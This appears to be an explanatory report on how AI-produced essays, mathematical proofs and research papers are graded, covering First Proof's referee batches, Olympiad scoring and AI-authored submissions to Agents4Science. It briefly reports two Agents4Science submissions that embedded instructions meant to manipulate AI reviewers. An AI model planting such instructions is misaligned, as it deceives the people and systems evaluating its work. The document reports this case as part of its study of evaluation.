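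The best model's ranking of the Cambridge assignments had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ranking. Earlier studies found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between human markers, so the model's result was within the human range. Agreement at Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan was near the bottom of that range or below it. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the models gave the right degree class to 63 per cent of Cambridge assignments, 53 per cent of Nottingham's and 35 per cent of Manchester Metropolitan's.

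All three models marked the best work too low and the weakest work too high. They also rewarded linguistic features such as length and range of vocabulary more than human markers did. The first error does not affect who wins a contest if the order of the entries stays the same, but the second can change that order. Averaging the three models' marks did not help, because they tended to make the same mistakes. A full rubric did not help either. Claude and Gemini were most accurate with no rubric, and GPT-5.4 with a condensed one. However, those rubrics described general standards for each grade and were less specific than a checklist about one novel.

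*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) also found relatively weak agreement between human scores and those from GPT and Llama models with no special training for the task. The models gave short or underdeveloped essays higher scores than people did. The research organisation RAND found average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points when AI graded open-ended answers with rubrics. Its best AI grader did at least as well as a small group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

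Random errors partly cancel over a long checklist, which is an advantage over a single mark. If a scorer got each of 176 items wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently, an essay's total would typically vary by only about five points. A bias shared across items, such as giving credit for mentioning a theme without discussing it, would not cancel.

### Comparing the rubric with readers

Another commenter on Penman's announcement proposed a test. After the contest, someone would read a random sample of essays without seeing their scores, rank them by quality and compare their ranking with the rubric's. This would test the rubric and the software together, and it could expose high-scoring essays that are tedious to read.

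The sample should include only one version from each entrant, because successive drafts are similar. It should also be fairly large, because with 20 essays, a measured correlation of 0.7 would be consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. The readers should include people other than Penman, who would probably overlook the same merits when reading the essays as when writing the rubric.

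*I've Solved Content Discovery! Conditions May Apply*, by the blogger philosophybear, reports a similar comparison without a rubric. Two Claude models scored 57 entries to a review contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Each model saw every essay in ten different pairs, five times first and five times second, and scored both essays out of ten. The combined ranking correlated at 0.76 with readers' votes, and four of the five finalists in the sample were in the AI's top five.

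That is a surprisingly good result for such a simple method, and it suggests that a checklist isn't always necessary. But the votes measured popularity with one blog's readers, and the sample left out all the contest's winners, mostly because their essays were too long. The entrants also weren't writing for an AI judge, and the correlation might fall if they knew about the judge and could resubmit every day.

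### What the contest can show about guiding AI

Penman's contest is better suited to studying people who use AI than to studying AI by itself. If entrants using the same model got very different scores, and their methods were recorded, others could learn which ways of prompting raise a score. Comparing literary scholars with experienced AI users would show whether knowing the subject or knowing the tool helps more. Both comparisons would need scores for individual essays, which the group totals do not provide.

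A high-scoring submission, like a prize-winning story written with AI, would be weak evidence of what a model can do alone. Entrants could also use earlier scores to decide what to change, and they were free to write without AI. The 23 unassisted essays are better evidence, but they may still understate what AI can do alone. The first commenter pointed out that a better scaffold, the software that organises a model's work, can greatly improve the model's results without skilled prompting. Penman could test this by letting an AI agent revise and resubmit its essay every 20 hours without human help, then comparing its final score with the entrants' scores.

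## Mathematical proofs graded by referees

A mathematical statement is true or false whatever a judge thinks of it, and grading a numerical answer takes almost no judgment if the marker has an answer key. But research mathematicians mostly want proofs, and someone has to read a proof to find out whether it works. In 2026 a group of mathematicians began testing AI systems on research problems, with referees who graded the proofs much as they would for a journal.

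### Why a proof in prose needs an expert reader

A proof starts from accepted facts and reaches its conclusion in steps. Writing out every step would make it far too long to read, so mathematicians omit the steps they expect readers to fill in and cite earlier papers for others. A referee has to decide whether the omitted steps are routine and whether the cited papers contain the results they are cited for, which a mathematician from another field often can't do.

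Knowing the right answer helps very little when referees grade the proof. One of the 2026 problems asked whether every object in a certain geometric family can shrink continuously to a point. The answer is no, which a model would have had an even chance of guessing.

Language models can make mistakes that are hard to find. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof about random processes in which OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used a theorem that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere. The difference between the two was the central difficulty of the problem, and the paper says a non-expert would struggle to find the error. On another problem, the model cited a real paper for a theorem that would have settled the question at once, but that paper contains no such result.

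AI graders have tended to be too generous to replace human graders. *QEDBench* (2026) compared AI marks for university-level proofs with marks from more than 1,000 hours of human grading. Claude Opus 4.5 inflated the average score by up to 0.18 and Llama 4 Maverick by up to 0.36. On the same scale, human graders gave the best model's proofs an average of 0.91. Newer models may do better, but a 2026 Olympiad entry described below had a similar problem.

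### What a formal proof checker would change

Lean, the proof-checking program that Clay's philosophy prototype also uses, removes much of the need for trust. If a person or an AI system writes a theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language, Lean can check the proof, so proving the theorem becomes an easy-to-verify task.

Lean also makes it possible to test models on problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests whether AI systems can prove or disprove 68 open conjectures from a list of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra settled two of them (3 per cent), four other AI models settled none, and no referee had to read the failed attempts.

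Lean can accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, so people still have to check that the formal statement means what the original one did. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents Lean translations of 50 theorems from a leading journal. Researchers reviewed the translations by hand, but AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. By October 2026, contributors to a collection of 3,604 formal statements had made 511 corrections for mistakes like these. When OpenAI released ten new results in August 2026, each with a Lean proof, the blogger thezvi warned in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the proofs did not guarantee that all ten established what OpenAI said they did.

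Lean also does not check whether a result is new or interesting. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems and another AI system then translated them into Lean. Mathematicians generally regard these problems as easy and little studied, and some already had published solutions. One of the problems had appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's Olympiad team.

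A formal proof may also assure mathematicians that a theorem is true without explaining why. The longest proof in *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra* (2026) has 333,557 lines, and a computer took more than a day to process it.

Most mathematicians still write proofs in prose, but AI is making it much easier to translate them into Lean. By October 2026, one AI system had produced formal proofs for 40 of the 50 journal theorems. If this continues, referees may spend less time checking steps and more time judging whether the statement is the right one and whether it matters.

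### The February trial

*First Proof* is a project by research mathematicians to test how well AI systems solve research questions without an expert's help. In the original design, described in *First Proof* (2026), mathematicians contributed ten questions that they had solved in their own work but not published, and the organisers posted the answers online in encrypted form. A model could not have memorised these proofs during training, although its training data could have covered similar problems.

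The organisers first tested public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, on the problems. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but experts judged only two of the proofs correct. In February 2026, the organisers gave everyone a week to attempt the problems with any system.

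There is no agreed score because the organisers neither graded the results nor enforced the rule against human mathematical help. OpenAI gave counts of five and six probably correct proofs, and mathematicians found a possible hole in at least one of the six. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that staff sometimes suggested the model retry strategies that had looked promising. They also asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts commented, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI's counts therefore reflect some human judgment as well as the model's ability.

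Google's team was stricter about human help. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) reports that nobody intervened while the team's system, Aletheia, produced solutions. But the team disclosed that it ran two versions of the system and used its own expertise to choose a preferred solution to each problem, which introduces a small selection effect.

Estimates of how many problems the AI systems solved between them also vary. Moskowitz gives at least six in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says "maybe eight" and adds that the models also produced thousands of pages of garbage. Moskowitz reports that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check.

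### How the second batch worked

For the second batch, the organisers ran every test themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. They again collected ten solved but unpublished problems, now with human proofs of up to eight pages instead of five. Another expert checked each human proof. Contributors also wrote down in advance what was new about their argument and how hard they thought the problem was, so they couldn't revise these opinions after seeing how the AI systems did.

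The organisers gave the candidate problems to several public models for up to 30 minutes each, and none solved any of the final ten. This screening makes the batch somewhat harder than a random sample of such problems, although the organisers dropped only two candidates at this stage.

Four systems took part. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call AI models many times to develop and check an answer. They were ProofCouncil, from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness, from a team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Momus, from a team at Princeton. Each system had one attempt at each of the ten problems and 24 hours to finish them all, and nobody could interact with it. Developers had to use publicly available models, which excluded the strongest internal ones.

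The organisers replaced the systems' names with random animal names, and two or three referees read each proof. The referees knew that an AI system had written it, but not which one. They met at Harvard for two days in June and chose between four grades:

- **Essentially flawless:** the only objections concern style.
- **Minor revisions:** the proof has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but the proof has a flaw that would take significant work to fix.
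- **Reject:** it isn't clear that anyone could rescue the strategy.

Some referees were unsure how to separate minor from major revisions, so the editors told them to call a revision minor if they would not need to see the correction after a competent specialist had fixed the gap.

The organisers also kept mathematical errors apart from poor scholarship. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions for bad writing or missing citations, and the published results show whether a referee asked for minor revisions because of a mathematical error or citations. This mattered most for Problem 2, which resembles a theorem that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had already published. ProofCouncil adapted parts of his paper line by line, including the labels, without citing it. The editors still passed the proof, though they thought a journal would probably have rejected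 it immediately if a person had submitted it.

### What the second batch found

The editors combined the referees' reports into one decision for each of the 39 proofs. There was no fortieth because errors in OpenAI's service stopped ProofCouncil from answering Problem 6. Counting the two higher grades as passes, the results were as follows:

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed | Cost |
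|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1,014 |

For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing proof. ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 5 was probably the most impressive. It used a different approach from the human proof and established a somewhat stronger result along the way, and all three referees called it essentially flawless. Momus had technical faults during its run, so its score may understate its ability.

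Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* credits ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with "four to five" problems and ProofCouncil with six or seven, because some proofs were close to the line between passing and failing. The editors' decisions give ChatGPT five and ProofCouncil six. ChatGPT's doubtful fifth may have been Problem 2, where the referees considered lowering the grade for a wrongly cited result but decided that the error was easy to fix. ProofCouncil's possible seventh may be Problem 6. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem, and the organisers think ProofCouncil could well have solved it too, since it runs mainly on that model.

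The harnesses were expensive for what they added. ProofCouncil cost $531 per problem passed and the Moonshot Harness cost $960, compared with about $23 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

The time a problem took people was a poor predictor of whether AI could solve it. The two contributors of Problem 6 had spent four to five months on the work that led to it, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because part of the human effort went into working out what to prove. Problem 4 had taken its contributor about two weeks at a third of his working time, and all four systems failed to solve it. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, suggests in Castelvecchi's *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026) that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything already published.

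That article's headline overstates the test's result. Mathematicians were certain to score ten out of ten, because the organisers accepted only problems that a mathematician had solved. Those mathematicians had also chosen problems in their own specialities and could take as long as they needed. A fair comparison would have other mathematicians try the same ten problems under the same time limit, with blind judging.

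### How referees graded a problem about weighted coins

Problem 3 is the easiest to explain. Suppose several coins each land heads with probability p, and each coin has a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If you toss them all, the total weight of the coins that land heads is p on average. The problem is to find every value of p for which the probability that this total is at least p is itself at least p, whatever the weights.

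The claim fails for p = 0.4. Take three coins that each have a weight of 1/3. One head gives a total of only 0.333, so reaching 0.4 takes at least two heads. The chance of this is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352,

which is less than 0.4. Similar examples rule out every other value between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2.

The claim is much harder to prove for small values of p. The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, noticed a connection with a famous conjecture that mathematicians have only partly proved, and used that connection to show that the claim holds for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. It may well hold up to 1/3, but they suspect that proving this would be about as hard as proving the conjecture.

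ProofCouncil missed the connection. It showed that the claim holds when p is 1/n for any whole number n, and when p is 2/n for any whole number n of 6 or more. The second family appeared to be new. Three referees recommended minor revisions because of the missing connection and missing citations, and the editors agreed.

The Moonshot Harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both tried to cover the whole range up to 1/3. Each relied on two intermediate results that don't seem to appear in the papers it cited. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of the harness's results and pointed out that even a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's would amount to an open conjecture. Every referee recommended rejecting both proofs. They also rejected Momus's answer, which repeated a published argument without credit and wrongly conjectured that the claim holds for almost no other values.

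An answer key would have been of little use here, because ProofCouncil's answer differs from the contributors' and both cover only part of the possible range. The referees had to decide whether ProofCouncil's claims were true and whether they were enough to count as a solution, and Lean could have done only the first.

### Where referees disagreed

The editors' summaries describe very little disagreement about whether a proof should pass. The clearest dispute was over ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8, which relied on a claim that the referees thought was probably true but could not find in the literature. They debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it. On Problem 1, one referee considered ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless and another wanted minor revisions. Neither disagreement affected whether the proof passed.

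However, the summaries probably make the referees look more independent than they were. The referees were all in the same building and could ask each other to clarify mathematical points, though the organisers told them to make their own judgments. Later uses of the data could also exaggerate how well referees agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the reports to test AI graders but keeps only proofs on which the referees agreed. An AI that does well on that test may still do badly on borderline cases.

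Agreement among the referees also doesn't rule out shared mistakes. Journals often take six months or more to referee a proof, while each of these referees read up to four in two days, so they may all have missed some errors. Researchers could estimate how many by translating the 17 passing proofs into Lean.

The referees differed more over style. On Problem 7, they accepted both ProofCouncil's and ChatGPT's proofs as correct, but some thought ProofCouncil's was closest to how a mathematician would write, and others preferred ChatGPT's.

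### The third batch

In October 2026 the organisers tested five systems on ten new problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now using newer models, solved nine and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself, for $36. Every problem received at least one correct solution. Humanize solved none. It is a harness built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anybody can download.

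The referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Wrong answers could receive negative scores, so a system could do better by submitting nothing when its answer was likely to be wrong. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), Anthropic's entry, Siege, left some problems unanswered. Leaving a problem unanswered saves mathematicians from spending hours finding the mistake in a confidently written but worthless proof.

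The separate scores show that the systems were better at solving problems than at writing up their solutions. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's received negative average scores for exposition.

OpenAI's models went from five correct solutions in June to seven in October, which is weak evidence of improvement. A model with a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem would solve at least seven of ten about 17 per cent of the time. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two batches into one success rate, because the problems and the scoring changed. The organisers' press release says ProofCouncil solved two more problems than in the second batch, which implies a June score of seven, not six. The press release presumably counts the problem that ProofCouncil couldn't answer because of the technical failure.

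The evidence looks stronger with February included, when only two of the public models' proofs held up. If nine successes fell at random among the 20 problems from February and October, seven or more would land in October's ten only about 3.5 per cent of the time. The two sets of problems could differ in difficulty, but the organisers allowed longer human proofs in October, which if anything should have made that month's problems harder.

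### Official and self-arranged grading at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems, each worth seven points. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced scores of 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* confirms that the organisers certified Google DeepMind's score, while OpenAI chose former medallists to grade its answers. OpenAI's score may well be right, since Olympiad problems have known solutions and former medallists can recognise a complete proof. Awarding one or two points for an incomplete attempt takes more judgment, and the official graders have a detailed marking scheme for that.

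An entry in 2026 shows how self-arranged grading can overestimate a score. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system based on NVIDIA's Nemotron models that took part officially. Official graders gave it 30 points, one more than it needed for gold. The system's own AI graders had estimated about 32, and so did a separate panel of AI models that assessed the proofs afterwards.

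The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each. Both sets of AI graders gave the same flawed proofs too many points, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right. A two-point error is modest, but it would have been enough to raise a score from just below the gold threshold to a gold medal.

The system kept working on Problem 6 after the deadline and found a better proof. Independent mathematicians who had not seen the official marking scheme gave it four points out of seven. Moshkov and colleagues report this score separately and say it is not official.

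Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, claimed perfect scores at the same Olympiad, where only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved one. Xiaohongshu says in an AFP report published by The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, that its model worked without human intervention and that the company sent the solutions to the organisers for grading. This is plausible, since official graders also marked NVIDIA's entry. The report does not say who graded Huawei's. It cites the official scoreboard for the seven students' scores, but only the companies for the AI scores. The headline of Chen (2026), *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, uses Xiaohongshu's English name and treats the score as an established fact.

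The claims have the following support:

| Year | System | Score | Who graded it | Did the organisers confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Official graders | Yes |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Three former medallists | No |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | Official graders, according to its developers | Unclear |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | The organisers, according to Xiaohongshu | Unclear |
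| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | Unclear | Unclear |

The investor Deedy Das also gave the 2026 problems to four AI models and said that all four scored 42. He may be right, but his report is much weaker evidence than an official score unless he explains who marked the proofs. If an AI model marked them, the Nemotron result is a reason for caution, at least about the hardest problems.

### What essay contests could borrow

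Organisers of an essay contest could copy most of First Proof's procedure, including running the models themselves and publishing every referee's report. By running the models, they would know how each essay was produced, whereas the AI Philosophy Competition relies on methodology reports.

The test that separated minor from major revisions would also work fairly well for philosophy. A referee could ask whether a competent author could repair the argument without anyone needing to check the repair, which is more precise than asking whether an essay is "good".

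The agreement between referees may not carry over to philosophy. When a proof relies on a false claim, a referee can construct a counterexample, as on the coin problem, and the other referees can check it. Philosophers use counterexamples too, but they often disagree about whether one succeeds. Suppose an essay argues that an action is wrong only if it harms someone. One referee may think that a harmless broken promise refutes this, while another may deny that breaking such a promise is wrong, and neither can show that the other has made an error.

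Content is also harder to separate from scholarship in an essay than in a proof. A proof that copies its method from an uncredited paper is still correct, so the editors could pass it and record the citation problem separately. An essay that takes its main idea from an uncredited source has lost much of what a judge would reward.

First Proof also supplies the question, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose a good one. The organisers acknowledge that asking good questions and developing new concepts matter at least as much as proving things, and they don't yet know how to test AI on either. One organiser told Moskowitz that a colleague had used AI to generate 100 research questions over several months, and that one of them was really good.

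Researchers could use the third batch to estimate how much of the referees' agreement would carry over to an essay contest. The same referees scored the same texts for both correctness and exposition, so it is possible to calculate how closely they agreed on each. If they agreed well on correctness but poorly on exposition, most of their agreement would come from the mathematics, and researchers should expect less agreement in an essay contest.

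## AI-written research papers before peer reviewers

Mathematicians supplied the questions in First Proof, so its referees only had to judge the answers. Peer reviewers, usually working from the finished text, also have to judge whether a research paper's question is worth asking, whether the evidence bears on it and whether the conclusions follow from the evidence.

### How peer review decides

An editor or conference chair sends each submission to a few researchers in the field, often without the authors' names. These reviewers list its strengths and weaknesses and usually score it. At a conference, a more senior researcher called a meta-reviewer or area chair then weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Most reviewers are volunteers who spend a few hours on a paper. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that NeurIPS, a leading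 machine learning conference, asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line.

Acceptance means different things at different venues. A workshop is a small meeting attached to a conference, where researchers often present early results. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual acceptance rate as 60 to 80 per cent for machine learning workshops and 20 to 30 per cent for the main conferences. Those conferences are the most prestigious places to publish in computer science, as journals are in most other sciences. Journals vary too much in selectivity to give a single acceptance rate, but their reviewers can ask for several rounds of changes, which takes months. Nature received *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) in July 2025 and accepted it the following February.

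### AI Scientist-v2 at a workshop

That article and Yamada and colleagues' report describe an experiment by the company Sakana AI and its university collaborators. Their system, The AI Scientist-v2, uses language models to propose a research idea, search the literature, write and run the code, draw the figures and write the paper. It tries many versions of each experiment and continues from those a model rates best.

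The team submitted papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The workshop invites negative results, which are reports that a promising idea failed.

The team chose among the system's outputs at two points. The system produced about 20 ideas on the workshop's theme, and about 20 more after the team changed the system's instructions to favour practical applications. The team picked three of these roughly 40 ideas. The system then ran each idea several times from different random starting points and wrote a complete paper each time. The team read the papers and submitted the best one for each idea. Nobody edited the code, figures or text.

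Yamada and colleagues do not report how many papers the system wrote in total. They compare themselves to a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit, and say they wanted to know whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, not how often it would.

The two accounts give different reasons for the choices. Yamada and colleagues say they looked for coherence and scientific quality. Lu and colleagues list three criteria: fit with the workshop's topic, correct formatting, and whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea. The code check matters most because faulty code is hard to notice from a paper's text, so the team could remove papers whose faults the reviewers would probably have missed.

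The workshop received 43 submissions, including the three from the system. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), reviewers knew that AI might have written some papers but not which ones, and they could decline to review papers that might be AI-generated. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which placed it in roughly the top 45 per cent of submissions and above the average score needed for acceptance. The other two did not reach that score.

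The team had agreed with the organisers beforehand to withdraw any AI paper that did well enough, because researchers had not yet settled whether to publish such work. As a result, the organisers never held a meta-review, although the reviewers' scores are official. Sakana AI acknowledges that the organisers could in theory have rejected the paper at that stage, but Lu and colleagues write that it would in all likelihood have been accepted.

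One success in three submissions is also weak evidence of how good the system's papers usually are. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of papers. If each of the three had that chance, one or none would succeed about 22 per cent of the time. If each had only a 30 per cent chance, at least one would succeed about 66 per cent of the time. The result is therefore consistent with papers as good as the average submission or much worse.

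Another AI-generated paper got into a more selective venue, though with more human help. Kirgis and colleagues note that the company Intology reported that the main ACL conference, a leading venue for language research, had accepted a paper from its system Zochi. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

### What the workshop reviewers missed

Sakana AI's successful paper tested a way of training neural networks to handle new combinations of familiar symbols in arithmetic. The method penalises a network if its internal representation changes a lot from one symbol to the next. In the reported experiments, the penalty helped little and sometimes did harm.

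The team read the code and found an overlap of about 57 per cent between the training and test examples. The test was supposed to measure how well the network dealt with new combinations, but the network could answer repeated examples from memory. The conclusion that the penalty does not help with new combinations may still be right, but the experiment is poor evidence for it.

The team also found a chart that contradicted the paper's claim that one type of network did no better than another. In the chart, the first type did clearly better.

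The reviewers also seem to have misunderstood the method. The system had applied the penalty to the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each symbol as it enters the network. The reviewer who gave the paper 7 described a penalty on the hidden state, the network's running memory of earlier input. The team blamed the paper's unclear wording for this mistake. A second reviewer gave the paper 6 but reported a confidence of 2, which on the workshop's scale means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

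Human researchers make such errors too, and the same reviewers might have missed them in a human paper. The reviews are still evidence that the system can write a paper that looks like competent workshop research to people in the field, but they are much weaker evidence that its findings are correct. The team judged the paper borderline for the workshop and thought none of the three papers was good enough for ICLR's main conference.

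### Later work on the system

Lu and colleagues also used an AI reviewer to score papers that the AI Scientist wrote with different language models. Papers from newer models scored higher, and those from the most recent models approached the borderline for acceptance at a workshop.

They describe the AI reviewer as performing on par with people at predicting conference decisions. Their measure is balanced accuracy:

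balanced accuracy = (share of accepted papers it would accept + share of rejected papers it would reject) / 2.

On papers from 2025, the AI reviewer would have accepted 83 per cent of the papers that the conference accepted and rejected 48 per cent of those it rejected. The corresponding rates for human reviewers in a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS were 48 and 83 per cent. The two rates average about 66 per cent in both cases, but the AI reviewer tended to be too lenient, while the human reviewers tended to be too strict.

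A generous reviewer can still detect a trend, because it is generous to old and new models alike. But newer models write more polished prose, which an AI reviewer may reward even when the research is no better.

A later project removed the human selection of papers. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave AI agents a broad area, societal problems that can be studied with open data, and let them choose the question. Fujimura reports all five consecutive runs, and AI reviewers judged the resulting papers to be at or near workshop level. These five papers give a fairer picture of typical output than the best of an unknown number, although 13 development runs came first and no human expert graded the results.

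### Agents4Science

The AI Scientist's papers competed with human work at a venue designed for human authors. By contrast, Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required an AI system to be the first author and to have contributed substantially to planning, carrying out and writing up the research. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), by a team that entered, calls it the first venue to require AI authorship. People could be co-authors, but they had to state how much AI had contributed at four stages, from forming the hypothesis to writing the paper.

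Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, describe how the organisers chose the papers:

1. They received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete, which left 253.
2. Three AI models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each scored every paper from 1 to 6.
3. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews.
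4. The organisers considered both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers, or 19 per cent of the complete submissions.

That rate is similar to a main conference's, but the standard may have been quite different because all the submissions were AI-led papers. As in the AI Philosophy Competition, a paper could do well just by being better than other AI work.

The first round also depended heavily on Gemini, the most lenient judge, whose average score was 4.23, compared with 3.0 for Claude and 2.30 for GPT-5. A paper with a 6 from Gemini needed only a 3 from each of the others to go through. On the 79 papers that people also scored, Gemini's scores differed from the human expert's by 2.73 points on average, about three times as much as GPT-5's. Gemini's review of one paper described it as "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the paper might report only the experiments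 that had worked. No human expert reviewed the other 174 papers, so good work that the AI reviewers undervalued would have gone unnoticed.

Papers in which AI did at least 95 per cent of the work at every stage made up 23.3 per cent of submissions but only 14.9 per cent of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers tended to have more human involvement. The percentages imply about 59 such submissions and seven acceptances. If human involvement made no difference, seven or fewer would be accepted about 8 per cent of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. *The Denario project* (2025), which describes one of these papers, reports five fully AI-generated acceptances, perhaps because it uses a stricter definition.

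Made-up references were common. The organisers searched the web for every cited work and found at least one doubtful reference in more than half of the submissions. Two papers contained instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers accepted neither.

Bianchi and colleagues concluded that AI agents are promising research partners and that AI reviewers can catch some technical problems. They also reported that human reviewers found some papers technically correct but lacking creativity. Researchers tended to contribute more to hypotheses and experimental design, and to leave more of the analysis and writing to AI. One would expect this division of labour if models' taste lags behind their ability to carry out tasks, as Greenblatt believes.

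### Judges who already know the question

Kirgis and colleagues designed a harder test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They give an AI agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public. The paper's authors then review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the judges have already spent months on the same question.

They tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and the question was how to build a detector that warns when new data differs from what the model has seen. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for running experiments.

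The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The organisers stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators the organisers had surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

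The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper 2 and the detector paper 1.

The agents' first ideas were good and resembled the authors' own early approaches, but the agents gave up on them too quickly. In the detector project, the agent tried six approaches on small or artificial tests and dropped them all within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it settled on arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but chose its direction after five.

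The agents could ask an AI reviewer to assess each draft, but its feedback did not rescue the projects. In 15 rounds of revision, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later identified. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a better design. A reliable critic should make a writer's task easier, but these agents also needed better judgment to use the criticism.

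An ordinary reviewer might have been kinder to the detector paper. It reported a negative result with many checks, and someone new to the question could not easily tell whether the idea was hopeless or the agent had barely tried it. Someone who has worked on the problem for months knows which approaches deserve more time, which data would give a convincing test and what other researchers have already done. By contrast, reviewers at the Sakana AI workshop recommended a paper that also reported a negative result.

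The judges were co-authors of the study, knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. These biases could have lowered the scores, but both papers also exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. It would help to give some of the questions to human researchers outside the original team, with the same budget, and have the judges grade all the papers blind. Without that comparison, nobody knows how many competent people would also fail in six days.

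The team repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although that agent found real data to test on. Two questions are too few to judge AI research in general, and developers have released stronger models since. But the results show that a system can complete every step of a project and still make little progress on its question.

### A milestone that was hard to score

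Forecasters often use publication as a milestone because it sounds easy to verify. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who set the festival-film milestone, made ten predictions about what AI would do by the end of the year. In one of them, she gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would write from scratch a paper that could get published in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. She scored all ten in August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026).

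By then AI systems had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with formally verified proofs, and Cotra announced that AI had reached the milestone. Several people objected that AI could not explain the research well enough to write the paper. She then called the prediction ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. She added in a footnote that AI writing is poor enough that the strict version of the prediction might not come true by the end of the year.

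The prediction leaves at least four things open:

- **"From scratch"** could mean that the AI chooses the problem, or only that it starts without a partial proof.
- **"Write"** could mean finding the result or producing the whole text. As First Proof's third batch showed, a system can be good at the first and poor at the second.
- **"Could get published"** does not require anyone to submit the paper, so someone has to guess what the referees would say.
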